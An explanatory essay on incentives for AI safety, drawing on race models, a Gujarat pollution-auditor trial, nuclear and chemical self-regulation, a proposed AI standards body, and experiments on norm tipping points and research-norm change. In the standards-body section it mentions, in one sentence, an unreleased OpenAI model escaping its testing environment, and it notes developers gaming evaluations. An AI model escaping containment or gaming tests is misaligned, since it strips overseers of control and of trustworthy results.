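*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) uses a mathematical model to examine when penalties work better than rewards. Two teams at a time race for a large prize, and teams tend to copy whichever strategy has earned the most. A safe team moves at a speed of 1 and a reckless team at a higher speed, such as 1.5. If the reckless team wins, a disaster may wipe out everything it has gained.

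Two reckless teams together earn 1.5 times as much per round as two safe ones, multiplied by the chance of avoiding disaster, so the teams do better as a group by being reckless if the chance of disaster is below 1 − 1/1.5, or 33 per cent. But a reckless team that meets a safe one takes the whole prize, so recklessness tends to spread whenever the chance of disaster is below 1 − 1/(3 × 1.5), or 78 per cent. When the chance is between 33 and 78 per cent, teams tend to become reckless even though they would all do better if they were all safe.

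Han and colleagues then let safe teams respond to what others do. A safe team can slow a reckless rival, for example by reporting it to the authorities or refusing to work with it, or speed up another safe team by sharing knowledge or staff. Either response also slows the team that makes it somewhat.

| Chance of disaster | What teams do without incentives | Effect of penalties | Effect of rewards |
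|---|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Rush, which suits them as a group | Can hold back useful development | Little change |
| 33% to 78% | Mostly rush, though all would do better to be safe | Usually the stronger remedy | Help if they add much more speed than they cost |
| Above 78% | Stay safe | Little change | Little change |

In the middle range, even a crude penalty can deter recklessness. A safe team can stop a reckless rival completely, although it may also stop itself, and then neither team reaches the goal. Rewards have to be more efficient to work. If a team gives up 1.5 units of speed to add 3 to a safe partner's speed, the chance of disaster at which rewarding teams can compete with reckless ones falls from 78 to 44 per cent. But teams that accept help without giving any do better than those that give it, so the teams that give it remain rare. A public funder would not have this problem,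 because it is not competing with the teams.

Han and colleagues conclude that rewards are the safer choice while a technology's danger is unknown, and that penalties are better once the danger is clearly high. This advice depends on their model's assumption that a disaster harms only the reckless team. If a disaster also killed bystanders, society would want caution at much lower levels of risk, and waiting to be sure of the danger could be the worse mistake. Their model also treats safe development as harmless at any speed. In Gan's model, speed itself adds to the danger, so a reward that helped careful developers go faster could increase it.

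### The auditors of Gujarat

Most of these instruments depend on accurate reports of how careful a company has been. Independent auditors often write those reports, and the company they audit usually chooses and pays them. The best evidence on how this affects their honesty comes from factories in western India.

Since 1996, highly polluting plants in the state of Gujarat have had to hire a private auditor, who measures their pollution three times a year and reports to the state regulator. The regulator certified auditors and could decertify those who filed false reports, and no auditor could work for the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while doing the work properly cost about 40,000 at a typical plant, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

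Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system over two years. Their trial covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions around the state's two largest cities. About half, chosen at random, kept the old system. For the others, four things changed:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
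- A central pool paid every auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the engineers' earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the worst quarter earned 35,000.

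Near the end of the trial, the engineers also re-measured pollution at some of the plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported that 93 per cent of these plants were within the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the engineers found that 59 per cent were above it. The auditors had reported most plants as just below the limit, where a reading would attract little attention.

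| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Particulate readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings just below the limit, according to engineers | 19% | 14% |
| False reports of compliance, all pollutants | 29% | 5% |

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent. Many auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement came from the incentives rather than from better auditors.

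About six months after the last audits, pollution at plants under the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Nearly all of the fall was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, while the share of readings within the legal limits hardly rose. This fits the regulator's pattern of ordering closures or cutting off utilities in most cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but seldom when a plant was only slightly over. The size of the average effect also depends on a few very dirty plants. Capping the highest 1 per cent of readings reduced the estimate to 0.11.

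Because the trial introduced all four changes at once, it cannot show how much each one mattered. The pollution that auditors reported jumped just when accuracy began to affect their pay, which suggests that the pay change mattered. The trial also lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the engineers might eventually have begun to collude with the auditors.

### Who should pay AI evaluators

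Under the White House Accord, each company hires its own auditor. Anthropic's draft bill would let developers pay their evaluators as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. Evidence from Gujarat suggests that this condition would achieve little by itself, because an evaluator on a flat fee still has a reason to please a developer that can hire someone else next year.

An AI version of the Gujarat system would require no new science. Developers would pay a levy, and a public body would use the money to pay evaluators and assign them to developers. A second team would repeat some of the tests without warning, and evaluators who had missed something would earn less or lose their accreditation.

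But checking an AI evaluator's work is harder than checking a pollution reading. Two engineers who sample the same chimney should get similar numbers. If a second team gets dangerous help from a model that the first team passed, it has shown that the first team missed something, but the model may still be dangerous even when both teams fail to get such help. Few organisations can test frontier models well, so a public body has little choice of whom to assign. Developers will also worry about giving outsiders access to their most valuable secrets.

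Gujarat also had a regulator that acted when it found problems. In the year before the trial, it had disconnected the utilities of about one plant in ten. More honest audits reduced pollution because plant owners had reason to fear how the regulator would respond. The Accord gives nobody that role, so an accurate but damning audit would go to the company's own board.

### Two industries that policed themselves

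An industry can also set up its own body to inspect its members. The companies fund it, usually through membership fees, in the hope of protecting their shared reputation. But each company can benefit from that reputation without doing the work to maintain it, and two American industries dealt with this temptation very differently.

In March 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The companies that ran America's nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) the same year. Teams of its staff and of experienced operators from other plants visit each station and compare it with standards that often go beyond the law. If a company ignores the findings, according to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007), INPO's chief executive first approaches the company's chief executive, then if necessary its board, and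 can finally suspend the company's membership.

INPO had never needed to suspend a member, but the threat was serious because suspension would have limited the company's ability to get insurance. The industry's mutual insurer uses INPO's inspection reports to decide whether a plant is insurable. The blogger Devanney thinks a plant outside INPO would be nearly impossible to insure. American law also in effect makes nuclear operators insure one another, since all of them must contribute if an accident at one plant causes enough damage. Each operator therefore has a direct financial reason to want the others' plants inspected.

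The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) backs up INPO. It licenses plants, inspects them and fines offenders, according to the congressional watchdog GAO. INPO keeps its reports on individual plants confidential, which helps members speak frankly. But it has twice passed its assessment of a plant to the NRC, and in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown. The two bodies still work together and jointly prepared the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026).

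The chemical industry started its Responsible Care programme after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. From 1989 the main American trade association required its members, about 180 companies, to adopt codes covering more than 100 management practices. The codes did not specify how much pollution a company had to cut. Each company graded its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. The association could expel members that ignored the codes, but it never did so in the programme's first decade. One of its board members described the approach as gentle, with no threat behind it.

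King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) compared the emissions of companies in the chemical industry's Responsible Care program with those of other chemical companies, adjusting for the toxicity of each chemical and for the size and type of plant. Members polluted more than similar companies at the start, and in the main analysis they improved more slowly. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half, so a member could point to real progress while falling behind other companies. King and Lenox suggest that membership hid poor performance, because outsiders could not tell careful members from careless ones.

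The evidence that members improved no faster than non-members is stronger than the evidence that they improved more slowly. When King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between companies, the gap was no longer statistically significant, partly because few companies joined or left. Companies that found it hard to cut pollution may also have been the most likely to join. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to correct for this in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, a study of 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001. Where an owner had several plants, they predicted membership from pressures on the owner's other plants, since those pressures should not affect pollution at the plant being studied. They found no reduction in pollution from membership. In several of their analyses, membership raised toxic air pollution relative to output by 7 to 9 per cent, about as much as the industry normally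 cuts in a year.

King reports in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that the association later added outside inspectors and a system for disciplining members to the programme, and that the early signs were good. King considers sanctions the most important condition for effective self-regulation, followed by impartial checks. An industry body may struggle to impose sanctions itself, because antitrust law restricts how far competitors can punish one another. Successful programmes therefore often rely on the threat of sanctions from a regulator or another outside organisation.

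INPO's record looks much better, but it is harder to interpret. In the early 1980s a typical American reactor had six automatic shutdowns a year, and by 2007 most had none. Workers' radiation exposure and accident rates had fallen to about a seventh of their earlier levels. These are INPO's own figures, and since every operator belonged, researchers cannot compare members with non-members. The oversight was also flawed. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten deep into the reactor's steel lid. The campaign group POGO, in *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?*, had already accused the NRC of leaving safety problems unresolved for years. The accusation suggests that a regulator may relax when an industry seems to be policing itself.

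Nuclear operators also had an easier task than AI developers. A reactor that keeps shutting down loses money, so safe operation was often profitable too. For most of INPO's early history, the companies sold electricity in separate areas, so they could share what they learned without helping a competitor.

### The standards body that Hassabis proposed

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026), Hassabis proposed a body to test the most capable models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. It would set benchmarks to decide which models count as frontier models and exempt the rest. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The body might also coordinate a slowdown.

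Hassabis told Axios that the heads of the other major developers broadly agreed with his proposal for an AI watchdog, which he said should ideally be running before the end of the year (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). A week later, *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reported growing support. Hassabis modeled the proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which gets its money from the firms it regulates, as SiliconANGLE notes.

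| | INPO | Responsible Care in its first decade | Hassabis's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks | INPO staff and operators from other plants | Each company checks itself | The new body, with federal agencies and national laboratories |
| What they check | How a plant is run | Management practices | Models about to be released |
| What a failing company risks | Its insurance and the regulator's attention | Expulsion, which never happened | Nothing specified at first, later its access to the American market |
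| Who pays | Members | Members | Mostly the industry |

In its voluntary phase, the proposed body would improve on Responsible Care in one respect, because outsiders would run the tests. It would share the chemical programme's main weakness, since a developer that failed could still release its model. The mandatory phase would give the body more power than INPO has ever had, so a great deal depends on who decides when the tests are reliable enough to become compulsory. Hassabis does not say who that would be. Developers with a say in the decision would each have a reason to conclude that the tests need more work.

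Industry funding need not compromise the body. The Gujarat auditors became more honest when their money came from a pool that no single plant controlled, and a levy on all frontier developers could work the same way. But unless the law fixed the levy, the few companies paying it could jointly threaten to cut off the body's funding.

Developers could also game the tests by training a model to do well on benchmarks they had seen, or by keeping its scores just below the threshold for a frontier model. Hassabis partly answers both problems. The body would eventually write its own secret tests, and he expects companies to want the prestige of being a frontier laboratory. That prestige may do little to attract a company whose model would fail the tests.

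More seriously, the body would test models only just before developers released them, whereas INPO's inspectors watch how a plant operates from day to day. The OpenAI model that escaped from its testing environment was unreleased, so a pre-release review would have come too late. A body more like INPO would also inspect how developers train, store and use models internally.

The proposal also lacks anything like the nuclear industry's shared insurance. If every frontier developer had to help pay compensation for a disaster caused by any of them, each would have a financial reason to demand strict inspection of the others. Such a pool could not cover the worst catastrophes, and a small, careful company might resent paying for a large, careless one. But it would work against the race, because every developer would have to help pay for the harm a reckless rival caused.

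ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* questions why foreign developers would submit to American approval, and finds that the only motive on offer is access to the American market. China has called for a global organisation open to every country. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) responds to a similar offer that AI executives had made to the leaders of seven large democracies. It recommends accepting the offer, provided that governments and civil society help to set the standards and that someone can enforce them.

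## How many adopters a norm needs before it spreads

The standards body that Hassabis proposed would at first depend on developers volunteering their models, and each developer would want to know how many others would join. Most safety norms start in this position. Following one has disadvantages from the first day, but the benefit may come only once enough others follow it. *A research agenda for the study of social norm change* notes that moving early often has disadvantages even when people share reasons to change. The difficulty disappears if the norm passes its tipping point, the share of adopters beyond which it spreads without further campaigning. Researchers have used mathematical models and laboratory games to locate that point.

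### A model with a threshold

LaCroix and Mohseni (2021), in *The Tragedy of the AI Commons*, treat the adoption of AI ethics principles as a social dilemma. Principles were plentiful by then (a 2019 survey found 84 documents) but seemed to have little effect on what researchers did. In the model, AI researchers work in groups, such as laboratories or university departments, and each researcher either follows a proposed norm or ignores it. Five quantities determine what happens:

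- N is the number of people in a group.
- c is the cost of following the norm, as a share of what each person starts with. It could be time spent on precautions or a lucrative contract turned down.
- p* is the threshold, the share of the group that must follow the norm for it to work.
- r is the perceived risk, meaning how likely people think it is that something bad will happen if the group falls short of the threshold.
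- m is the perceived magnitude, the share of their holdings that everyone in the group would then lose.

If each person starts with 1 unit, the expected payoffs are:

| | Enough of the group follow the norm | Too few follow it |
|---|---|---|
| A person who follows the norm | 1 − c | 1 − rm − c |
| A person who ignores it | 1 | 1 − rm |

In both columns, the person who ignores the norm is better off by c. Following it pays only for someone whose choice decides whether the group reaches the threshold. That person spends c to avoid an expected loss of rm, so following the norm pays when

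chance of being decisive > c/(rm)

Only the product of r and m matters, so a 10 per cent chance of losing 80 per cent of everything has the same effect as an 80 per cent chance of losing 10 per cent. Real people may well react to them differently.

### Groups of five and groups of twenty

Suppose rm is 0.8, c is 0.1 and p* is 0.6. Following the norm is then worthwhile when the chance of being decisive exceeds 0.1/0.8, or 0.125.

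A group of five benefits only if at least three people follow the norm, so one person's choice is decisive when exactly two of the other four follow it. If a share x of all researchers follow the norm, the chance of this is 6x²(1 − x)². Adoption grows once that chance passes 0.125, which happens when x reaches about 17 per cent. It stops growing at about 83 per cent, because by then a group will probably have three followers without one more person joining, and the rest can benefit without following the norm.

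In a group of twenty where twelve people must follow the norm, one person's choice is decisive if exactly eleven of the other nineteen follow it. The chance of this is 75,582x¹¹(1 − x)⁸, where x is the share of researchers who already follow the norm. Following the norm is worthwhile only if this chance exceeds 12.5 per cent, which first happens when x is about 48 per cent. Adoption then rises to about 67 per cent, where the chance falls back to 12.5 per cent. In a group of a hundred, the chance of being decisive never rises above about 8 per cent, so following the norm is never worthwhile at the same threshold.

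| Change to the example | Chance of being decisive must exceed | Tipping point, groups of 5 | Tipping point, groups of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5% | 17% | 48% |
| Half the cost (c = 0.05) | 6.25% | 12% | 41% |
| Half the perceived danger (rm = 0.4) | 25% | 29% | None: following never pays |

Doubling the cost would have the same effect as halving the perceived danger. If the norm worked with only 30 per cent of the group following it, then with groups of twenty it would start to spread at about 17 per cent adoption instead of 48.

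These figures simplify LaCroix and Mohseni's simulation, in which people copy one another instead of calculating their best strategy. At each step, one of 100 researchers compares the average payoff of their own strategy with that of another researcher's. The larger the other strategy's advantage, the more likely the researcher is to copy it. With the settings in the paper, if ignoring the norm has an average payoff 0.1 higher, a follower who looks at a non-follower switches about 62 per cent of the time, and a non-follower who looks at a follower switches to the worse strategy about 38 per cent of the time. The simulation also adds random changes of strategy to represent experiments and mistakes.

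Chance can therefore carry a population across a tipping point in either direction. For some settings, a mix with a substantial share of followers would be stable if the population reached it, but the simulated population still spends most of its time with hardly anyone following the norm. The difference between 17 and 48 per cent reflects how strongly group size matters, but neither figure is a forecast.

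### Why global principles fit the model badly

LaCroix and Mohseni conclude that a norm has the best chance of spreading if following it requires little sacrifice, if people adopt it in small groups, and if they take the danger seriously. They also favour voluntary membership, because willing people can then find each other and others can copy their success. They advise against bundling many norms together, since someone who would accept each one separately may refuse the package.

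Global AI principles instead address one large group. When UNESCO, the United Nations' cultural and scientific agency, was drafting a recommendation on AI ethics for its 193 member states, LaCroix and Mohseni saw little reason to expect more from it than from the 84 earlier documents. They suggested starting with a few modest aims and letting each country work out the details, which would create smaller groups within the large one.

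UNESCO's members adopted the recommendation in November 2021. This doesn't test the paper's model, although it looks like a failed prediction because the paper counts ratifying such a text as cooperating. The model assumes that everyone who promises to follow a norm does so, but a government can approve a non-binding text with little effort. A real test would require governments to change how they buy and supervise AI, which could be a heavy burden.

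Some of the advice is less convincing for the most dangerous AI systems. LaCroix and Mohseni think overstating the consequences of failure may do less harm than understating them, but people who discover an exaggeration may discount the next warning, even if it is accurate. The advice on small groups also assumes that each group suffers only from its own failures. That is reasonable when a laboratory mishandles its data and loses its reputation, but a catastrophe caused by one frontier developer would hurt all the others too, however they were grouped.

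If a single careless developer is enough to cause the disaster, the threshold p* is 100 per cent. With five developers and the same costs as before, a developer is better off following the norm only if it thinks each rival is more than 59 per cent likely to follow it. With twenty developers, the figure is 90 per cent. Developers in a small industry still need less trust in one another than those in a large one, but far more than in the first example.

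### The committed minority

The adopters considered so far would all drop the norm as soon as it stopped benefiting them. In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) tested what happens when some people never give up a norm. They recruited 194 people online and put them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round the computer paired people at random and showed them a picture of a face, and both typed a name for it. If the names matched, each person gained 10 cents; otherwise each lost 10 cents. People could see only their own and their partner's choices. Every group soon settled on one name.

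The researchers then had some confederates in each group start using a different name and stick to it. The confederates made up less than 25 per cent of five groups and between 25 and 31 per cent of the other five. All five smaller minorities failed, and by the last round only 6 per cent of the other participants, on average, were using the new name. All five larger minorities won over most of their group. The largest minority that failed was 21 per cent and the smallest that succeeded was 25 per cent. In one pair of groups, the minority that succeeded had only one more confederate than the minority that failed.

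The result became famous as a 25 per cent rule for social change. Özden (2024), in *Social tipping points are probably overrated*, argues that people care much less about what to name a stranger's face than about eating meat or owning a car, and cites research on reusable cups that put the tipping point at 50 to 65 per cent. Özden also objects that the experimenters paid people to coordinate. This objection is weaker, because people in ordinary life often gain from doing what others do. But outside the laboratory, a new practice usually takes more money or effort than the old one. Centola and colleagues say that they do not expect 25 per cent to be a universal value.

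Results from ten small groups show that a stubborn minority well short of half can overturn a convention. In AI, the equivalent would be developers or engineers who test their models thoroughly whatever their rivals do. Signatories to a pledge who would abandon it under pressure would not count, even if they made up a quarter of the industry.

### When the old practice pays

In the experiment, a new name for a face is worth exactly as much as the old one. *Supplementary Materials for Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018) uses a computer model to test what would happen if one name were worth more. People in the model remember roughly their last dozen encounters and choose the name with the highest expected payoff, which is how often they have met it multiplied by what a match is worth. When the names are worth the same, a person switches after meeting the new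 one in more than half of those encounters. If a match on the old name is worth twice as much, the new one has to appear in more than two thirds of them. If a match on the new name is worth twice as much, one third is enough, and a committed minority of less than 10 per cent can change the whole group. Longer memories also slow change. If people remember their last 100 encounters, the minority has to be about 40 per cent.

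Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020), in *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, studied the same question with 1,020 students in 54 groups, mostly of 20 people. In every round, each student chose blue or green and met a random partner. At first everybody earned more from blue. Over time, one student after another began to earn more from green, until all of them did. But a student whose choice differed from the partner's paid a penalty, which rose with the share of the group choosing the other colour, so the first people to switch paid the most.

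The tipping point in this game is

0.5 − 0.5 × b/p

where b is the benefit of choosing the colour one prefers and p is the largest possible penalty. If the benefit is 40 per cent of the penalty, the tipping point is 30 per cent of the group. If it is 14 per cent of the penalty, the tipping point is 43 per cent. The researchers predicted that groups would rarely change if the tipping point was above 35 per cent, because too few people would be willing to go first.

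| Version of the game | Tipping point | Groups that changed to green |
|---|---|---|
| Basic version | 43% | 0 of 6 |
| Larger benefit | 30% | 6 of 6 |
| Smaller penalty | 23% | 5 of 6 |
| Students set the penalty themselves | 40% on average | 1 of 6 |
| Opinion poll during the game | 43% | 5 of 6 |
| Information about preferences in other groups | 43% | 4 of 6 |
| Reward for choosing the winning colour longest | 43% | 3 of 6 |
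| Smaller groups | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Instant information about others' choices | 43% | 1 of 6 |

The students who set their own penalties made it harder to reach an outcome that nearly all of them would have preferred. *Social tipping points and forecasting norm change*, the researchers' summary for a general audience, reports that those who still preferred blue began by setting high penalties. Students who wanted to change then raised theirs too, to avoid the cost of a messy transition. Even in groups that did change, most of the students who moved first would have earned more if everyone had stayed with blue. The smaller groups did better than those in the basic version, as LaCroix and Mohseni would expect, but they earned the least of all because their transitions took so long.

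In all these groups, the new colour eventually paid everyone more. But a developer may still profit from skipping tests after the rest of the industry has started testing, as in the models of racing. The benefit b is then negative, and the formula gives a tipping point above one half, though the experiment did not test this case. If testing costs a developer a fifth of the largest penalty it could suffer for acting differently from the others, 60 per cent of the industry must test before the rest have a reason to follow, and if testing costs as much as that penalty, no share is large enough.

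Stronger disapproval can then help. Doubling the penalty in this example lowers the tipping point from 60 to 55 per cent. When the new practice is the profitable one, stronger disapproval raises the tipping point and protects the old habit. In the formula, pressure to conform favours whatever most people already do, so a safety norm gains little from it until the norm is common.

### Support that people keep to themselves

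A norm can also be closer to its tipping point than people realise. *Modelling social norms* lists several reasons why practices survive even when people privately dislike them. One is preference falsification, in which people publicly express a view they don't hold. Another is pluralistic ignorance, in which they wrongly believe that few others share their private view.

Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, found that the vast majority of young married men in Saudi Arabia privately supported women working outside the home but substantially underestimated how many similar men agreed, a pattern known as pluralistic ignorance. When the researchers told some of the men the true figure, those men became more willing to help their wives look for work. Months later, their wives were more likely to have applied and interviewed for a job outside the home.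 This is unusually good evidence because the researchers tracked what families did as well as what the men said.

People in many countries misjudge each other's views on climate change in the same way. Our World in Data describes a survey in 125 countries in which 69 per cent of people said they would give 1 per cent of their income to tackle climate change. On average, they guessed that only 43 per cent of their compatriots would say the same. Some of the 69 per cent would no doubt change their minds when they had to pay. But people who would contribute if others did are less likely to start when they underestimate how many others are willing.

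The poll in the blue and green experiment revealed little new, because Andreoni and colleagues had told every student in advance how preferences would shift. It probably worked instead by giving everyone a moment when they could expect the others to switch. Instant information about what others were choosing did not help. It quickly showed would-be leaders that most people were still choosing blue, and fewer of them tried to start a change than in the basic version.

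An AI company could anonymously poll its engineers on whether they would support delaying a release for more tests. Sharing the results might encourage them to speak up, while sharing an early count of how many teams had delayed a release might discourage them. But if engineers have been overestimating how much their colleagues care about caution, the poll results will weaken the norm.

### A few large firms instead of many equal people

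All these models and experiments involve people who count equally and can freely copy each other. But a few companies and governments dominate frontier AI. They differ enormously in resources and hide much of what they do, and a small developer cannot simply copy a large one's safety team that seems to work. The share of developers that have adopted a norm means little if the one that hasn't trains the most powerful model. Finnemore and Sikkink put the tipping point for states at roughly a third, but some states also count for more than others.

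The threshold model also works for developers of unequal size, and not all of the results are discouraging. Suppose a norm works only if the developers who follow it control at least 60 per cent of the industry's computing power. One developer has half of it and four others have an eighth each. The costs and dangers are the same as in the first example, so a developer benefits from following the norm when the chance that its choice decides whether the norm works is above 12.5 per cent. The four small developers cannot reach 60 per cent without the large one, so they have no reason to follow if it refuses. The large developer needs only one small partner, so it benefits from following if it thinks each small developer is more than about 3 per cent likely to follow. Once it commits, each small developer benefits from following if it thinks each of the other three is less than 50 per cent likely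 to do so.

Campaigners in such an industry should therefore care more about which developer adopts a norm than about how many do. In the example, the largest developer can also block the norm. If it would lose more by slowing down than it expects to lose in a disaster, it will refuse, and the norm fails for everyone. Climate policy researchers have begun to study inequality more systematically. *Co-evolution of risk and cooperation in climate policies under wealth inequality* uses a similar threshold game with rich and poor players, and lets the perceived risk change along with their behaviour. Changes in perceived risk matter for AI too, because a norm that prevents accidents may make the danger look smaller and so weaken people's reason to follow it.

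The objection has less force inside companies and research communities, which are closer to what LaCroix and Mohseni set out to model. The thousands of engineers and scientists who work on AI are much more equal to one another than their employers are, and they watch and copy each other, including when they change jobs. Their managers can still introduce or abolish a testing rule regardless of how many staff support it, but how carefully people test may well depend on how many of their colleagues take it seriously.

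## How safety and ethics norms change among researchers

Researchers review one another's papers, train new researchers and carry habits from job to job, so a standard can spread among them even when their employers don't care about it. Scientists have changed their standards before, including those for experimenting on patients and sharing data. Those cases give some idea of which methods work for changing standards, and AI researchers have already tried several of them.

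### How a field changes its standards

Many changes begin with a scandal. From 1932 the US Public Health Service watched syphilis run its course in hundreds of Black men in Tuskegee, Alabama, and left them untreated even after penicillin became available. The press exposed the study in 1972, and two years later Congress passed a law that put research on human subjects under review boards. The Public Health Service had required its grant-holders to set up such boards since 1966, so Congress had a model to extend. Public attention fades after a scandal, so reformers can make better use of it if they have a remedy ready.

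Respected messengers can help change norms without waiting for a disaster. Baum recommended them for AI because developers are more likely to listen to people they admire. In October 2026, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research underlies modern AI, joined 400 scientists in calling for an international AI regulator and for companies to make AI breaches public (Nichols, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*). But prestige can also hold a field back. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) found that after 452 eminent life scientists died early, outsiders published markedly more in those scientists' fields.

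Training changes researchers' norms more slowly. Students learn what is acceptable largely by watching their supervisors, so an ethics course may achieve little if those supervisors ignore what it teaches.

Peer disapproval is quick, but it depends on what peers know and are willing to say. When the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced in November 2018 that he had helped create gene-edited babies, scientists around the world condemned him. His university dismissed him, and a Chinese court later sentenced him to three years in prison. Yet several American scientists had known of his plans, and none had raised a public alarm.

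Journals, conferences and funders can do more to change norms than individual colleagues can, because researchers need publications and money. In 2004 a group of leading medical journals announced that they would stop publishing clinical trials that were not listed in a public register. The rule took effect in 2005, and the number of trials on the main American register rose from 13,153 in May of that year to 22,714 in October.

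Journals made trial registration compulsory, but the rule did less for the quality of the entries. Mathieu and colleagues (2009) checked 323 published trials and found that researchers had adequately registered fewer than half. In nearly a third of the adequately registered trials, the main outcome in the paper differed from the one in the register. Few editors compared papers with their register entries.

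### From possible to required

Brian Nosek, a psychologist who co-founded the Center for Open Science, arranged these methods into five steps in his *Strategy for Culture Change* (2019). Each step builds on the ones before it. His main example is preregistration, in which researchers record their hypotheses and planned analysis before they see the data. This makes it harder to try many analyses and report only the one that worked.

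| Step | What reformers provide | Example from preregistration |
|---|---|---|
| Make it possible | Infrastructure | A public registry that stores dated plans |
| Make it easy | Good tools | Templates that take researchers through the questions |
| Make it normal | Visible examples | Badges on published papers |
| Make it rewarded | Incentives | Journals that accept a study on the strength of its plan, whatever the result |
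| Make it required | Policy | Journals or funders that refuse work without a plan |

The order matters because when a requirement comes too early, people lack the tools to comply or resent being told to. They may then comply only on paper, as some of the medical researchers did.

In psychology, the process also began with a shock. In 2015 a large team led by Nosek repeated 100 published studies. While 97 per cent of the original studies had reported a statistically significant result, only 36 per cent of the repeats did. The journal *Psychological Science* had by then begun to award badges to papers with open data. Kidwell and colleagues (2016) found that the share of its papers reporting open data rose from under 3 per cent before the badges to 39 per cent in the first half of 2015, while the share in comparable journals hardly changed.

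This was not a randomised trial, and the journal introduced other reforms at about the same time. In a later randomised trial at the medical journal *BMJ Open*, offering authors badges made no noticeable difference. Badges may work mainly in fields where researchers already want to change.

Publication incentives have had clearer results. In a registered report, the journal reviews the plan and commits to publishing the study before anyone knows the results. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The first hypothesis was supported in 96 per cent of the ordinary papers but only 44 per cent of the registered reports. Researchers may choose registered reports for riskier ideas, but a gap that large suggests many disappointing results used to go unpublished.

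Estimates of the uptake of open research practices depend heavily on what one counts. Ferguson and colleagues (2023) surveyed economists, political scientists, psychologists and sociologists who had published in leading journals or were doctoral students in top departments. By 2020 nearly 90 per cent had used at least one open practice, such as posting data or preregistering a study. Hardwicke and colleagues (2022) examined a random sample of psychology papers from 2014 to 2017 and found that only about 3 per cent mentioned preregistration. The survey counted a researcher who had posted one dataset as an adopter, even if they posted no data from later studies.

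The survey also found that researchers underestimated how common open practices were in their own fields, much as Saudi husbands misjudged one another's views on women working. Some researchers who would adopt a practice if it were normal may not realise that it already is.

Reproducibility norms in machine learning have changed in the same way. In 2019, NeurIPS, one of the field's largest conferences, encouraged authors to submit their code and added a checklist on how they had run their experiments. According to Pineau and colleagues (2021), the share of accepted papers with code rose from under half the year before to about three quarters. But sharing code brings authors citations and users, while spending a month looking for dangers in a model may bring them nothing except a reason not to publish it.

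### Asilomar and recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it in bacteria, a promising technique called recombinant DNA. Some worried that they might create a bacterium that spread cancer genes or resisted antibiotics. In July 1974, before the research had hurt anyone, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment until they understood the dangers better. As far as anyone knows, everyone complied.

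About 140 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide how to end the pause. They agreed that most experiments could go ahead under precautions that matched the estimated risk. Riskier work required more secure laboratories and bacteria weakened so that they could not survive outside them. They postponed a few experiments, such as copying genes for potent toxins. Some eminent participants, including James Watson, objected to the restrictions.

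Both conscience and legal risk influenced the participants. On the last evening, lawyers told the scientists that they and their universities could be liable if someone caught a disease from an experiment. According to several accounts of the meeting, this session made the participants more willing to accept firm rules the next morning.

The agreement could not be enforced until June 1976, when the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, issued detailed guidelines. Researchers who broke them could lose their grants, and universities had to set up committees to review experiments. After Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, tried a genetic treatment on two patients abroad in 1980 without his university's approval, the NIH took away some of his funding, and he gave up his post as head of department.

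Companies received no NIH money, so following the guidelines was voluntary for them. In 1977, the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, passed a law that applied to everyone who did such research there, including companies. Congress debated national legislation but passed none. The NIH relaxed its rules starting in the late 1970s, as experiments showed that the dangers were smaller than scientists had feared.

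Asilomar is good evidence that researchers can agree to limit their own research, and that a funder can turn their agreement into a rule within a year and a half. It is weaker evidence that they can hold back for long, because the pause lasted less than a year and scientists expected to resume the work.

Berg himself doubted that others could easily repeat the 1975 Asilomar meeting. He wrote in *Nature* in 2008 that most of the scientists involved had worked in public institutions and could speak freely, whereas many of their successors had commercial interests to protect. Genentech, the company that did most to create the biotechnology industry, was founded a year after the meeting. AI researchers would have to hold a similar meeting with their industry already established, and the most capable models belong to companies that do not depend on public grants.

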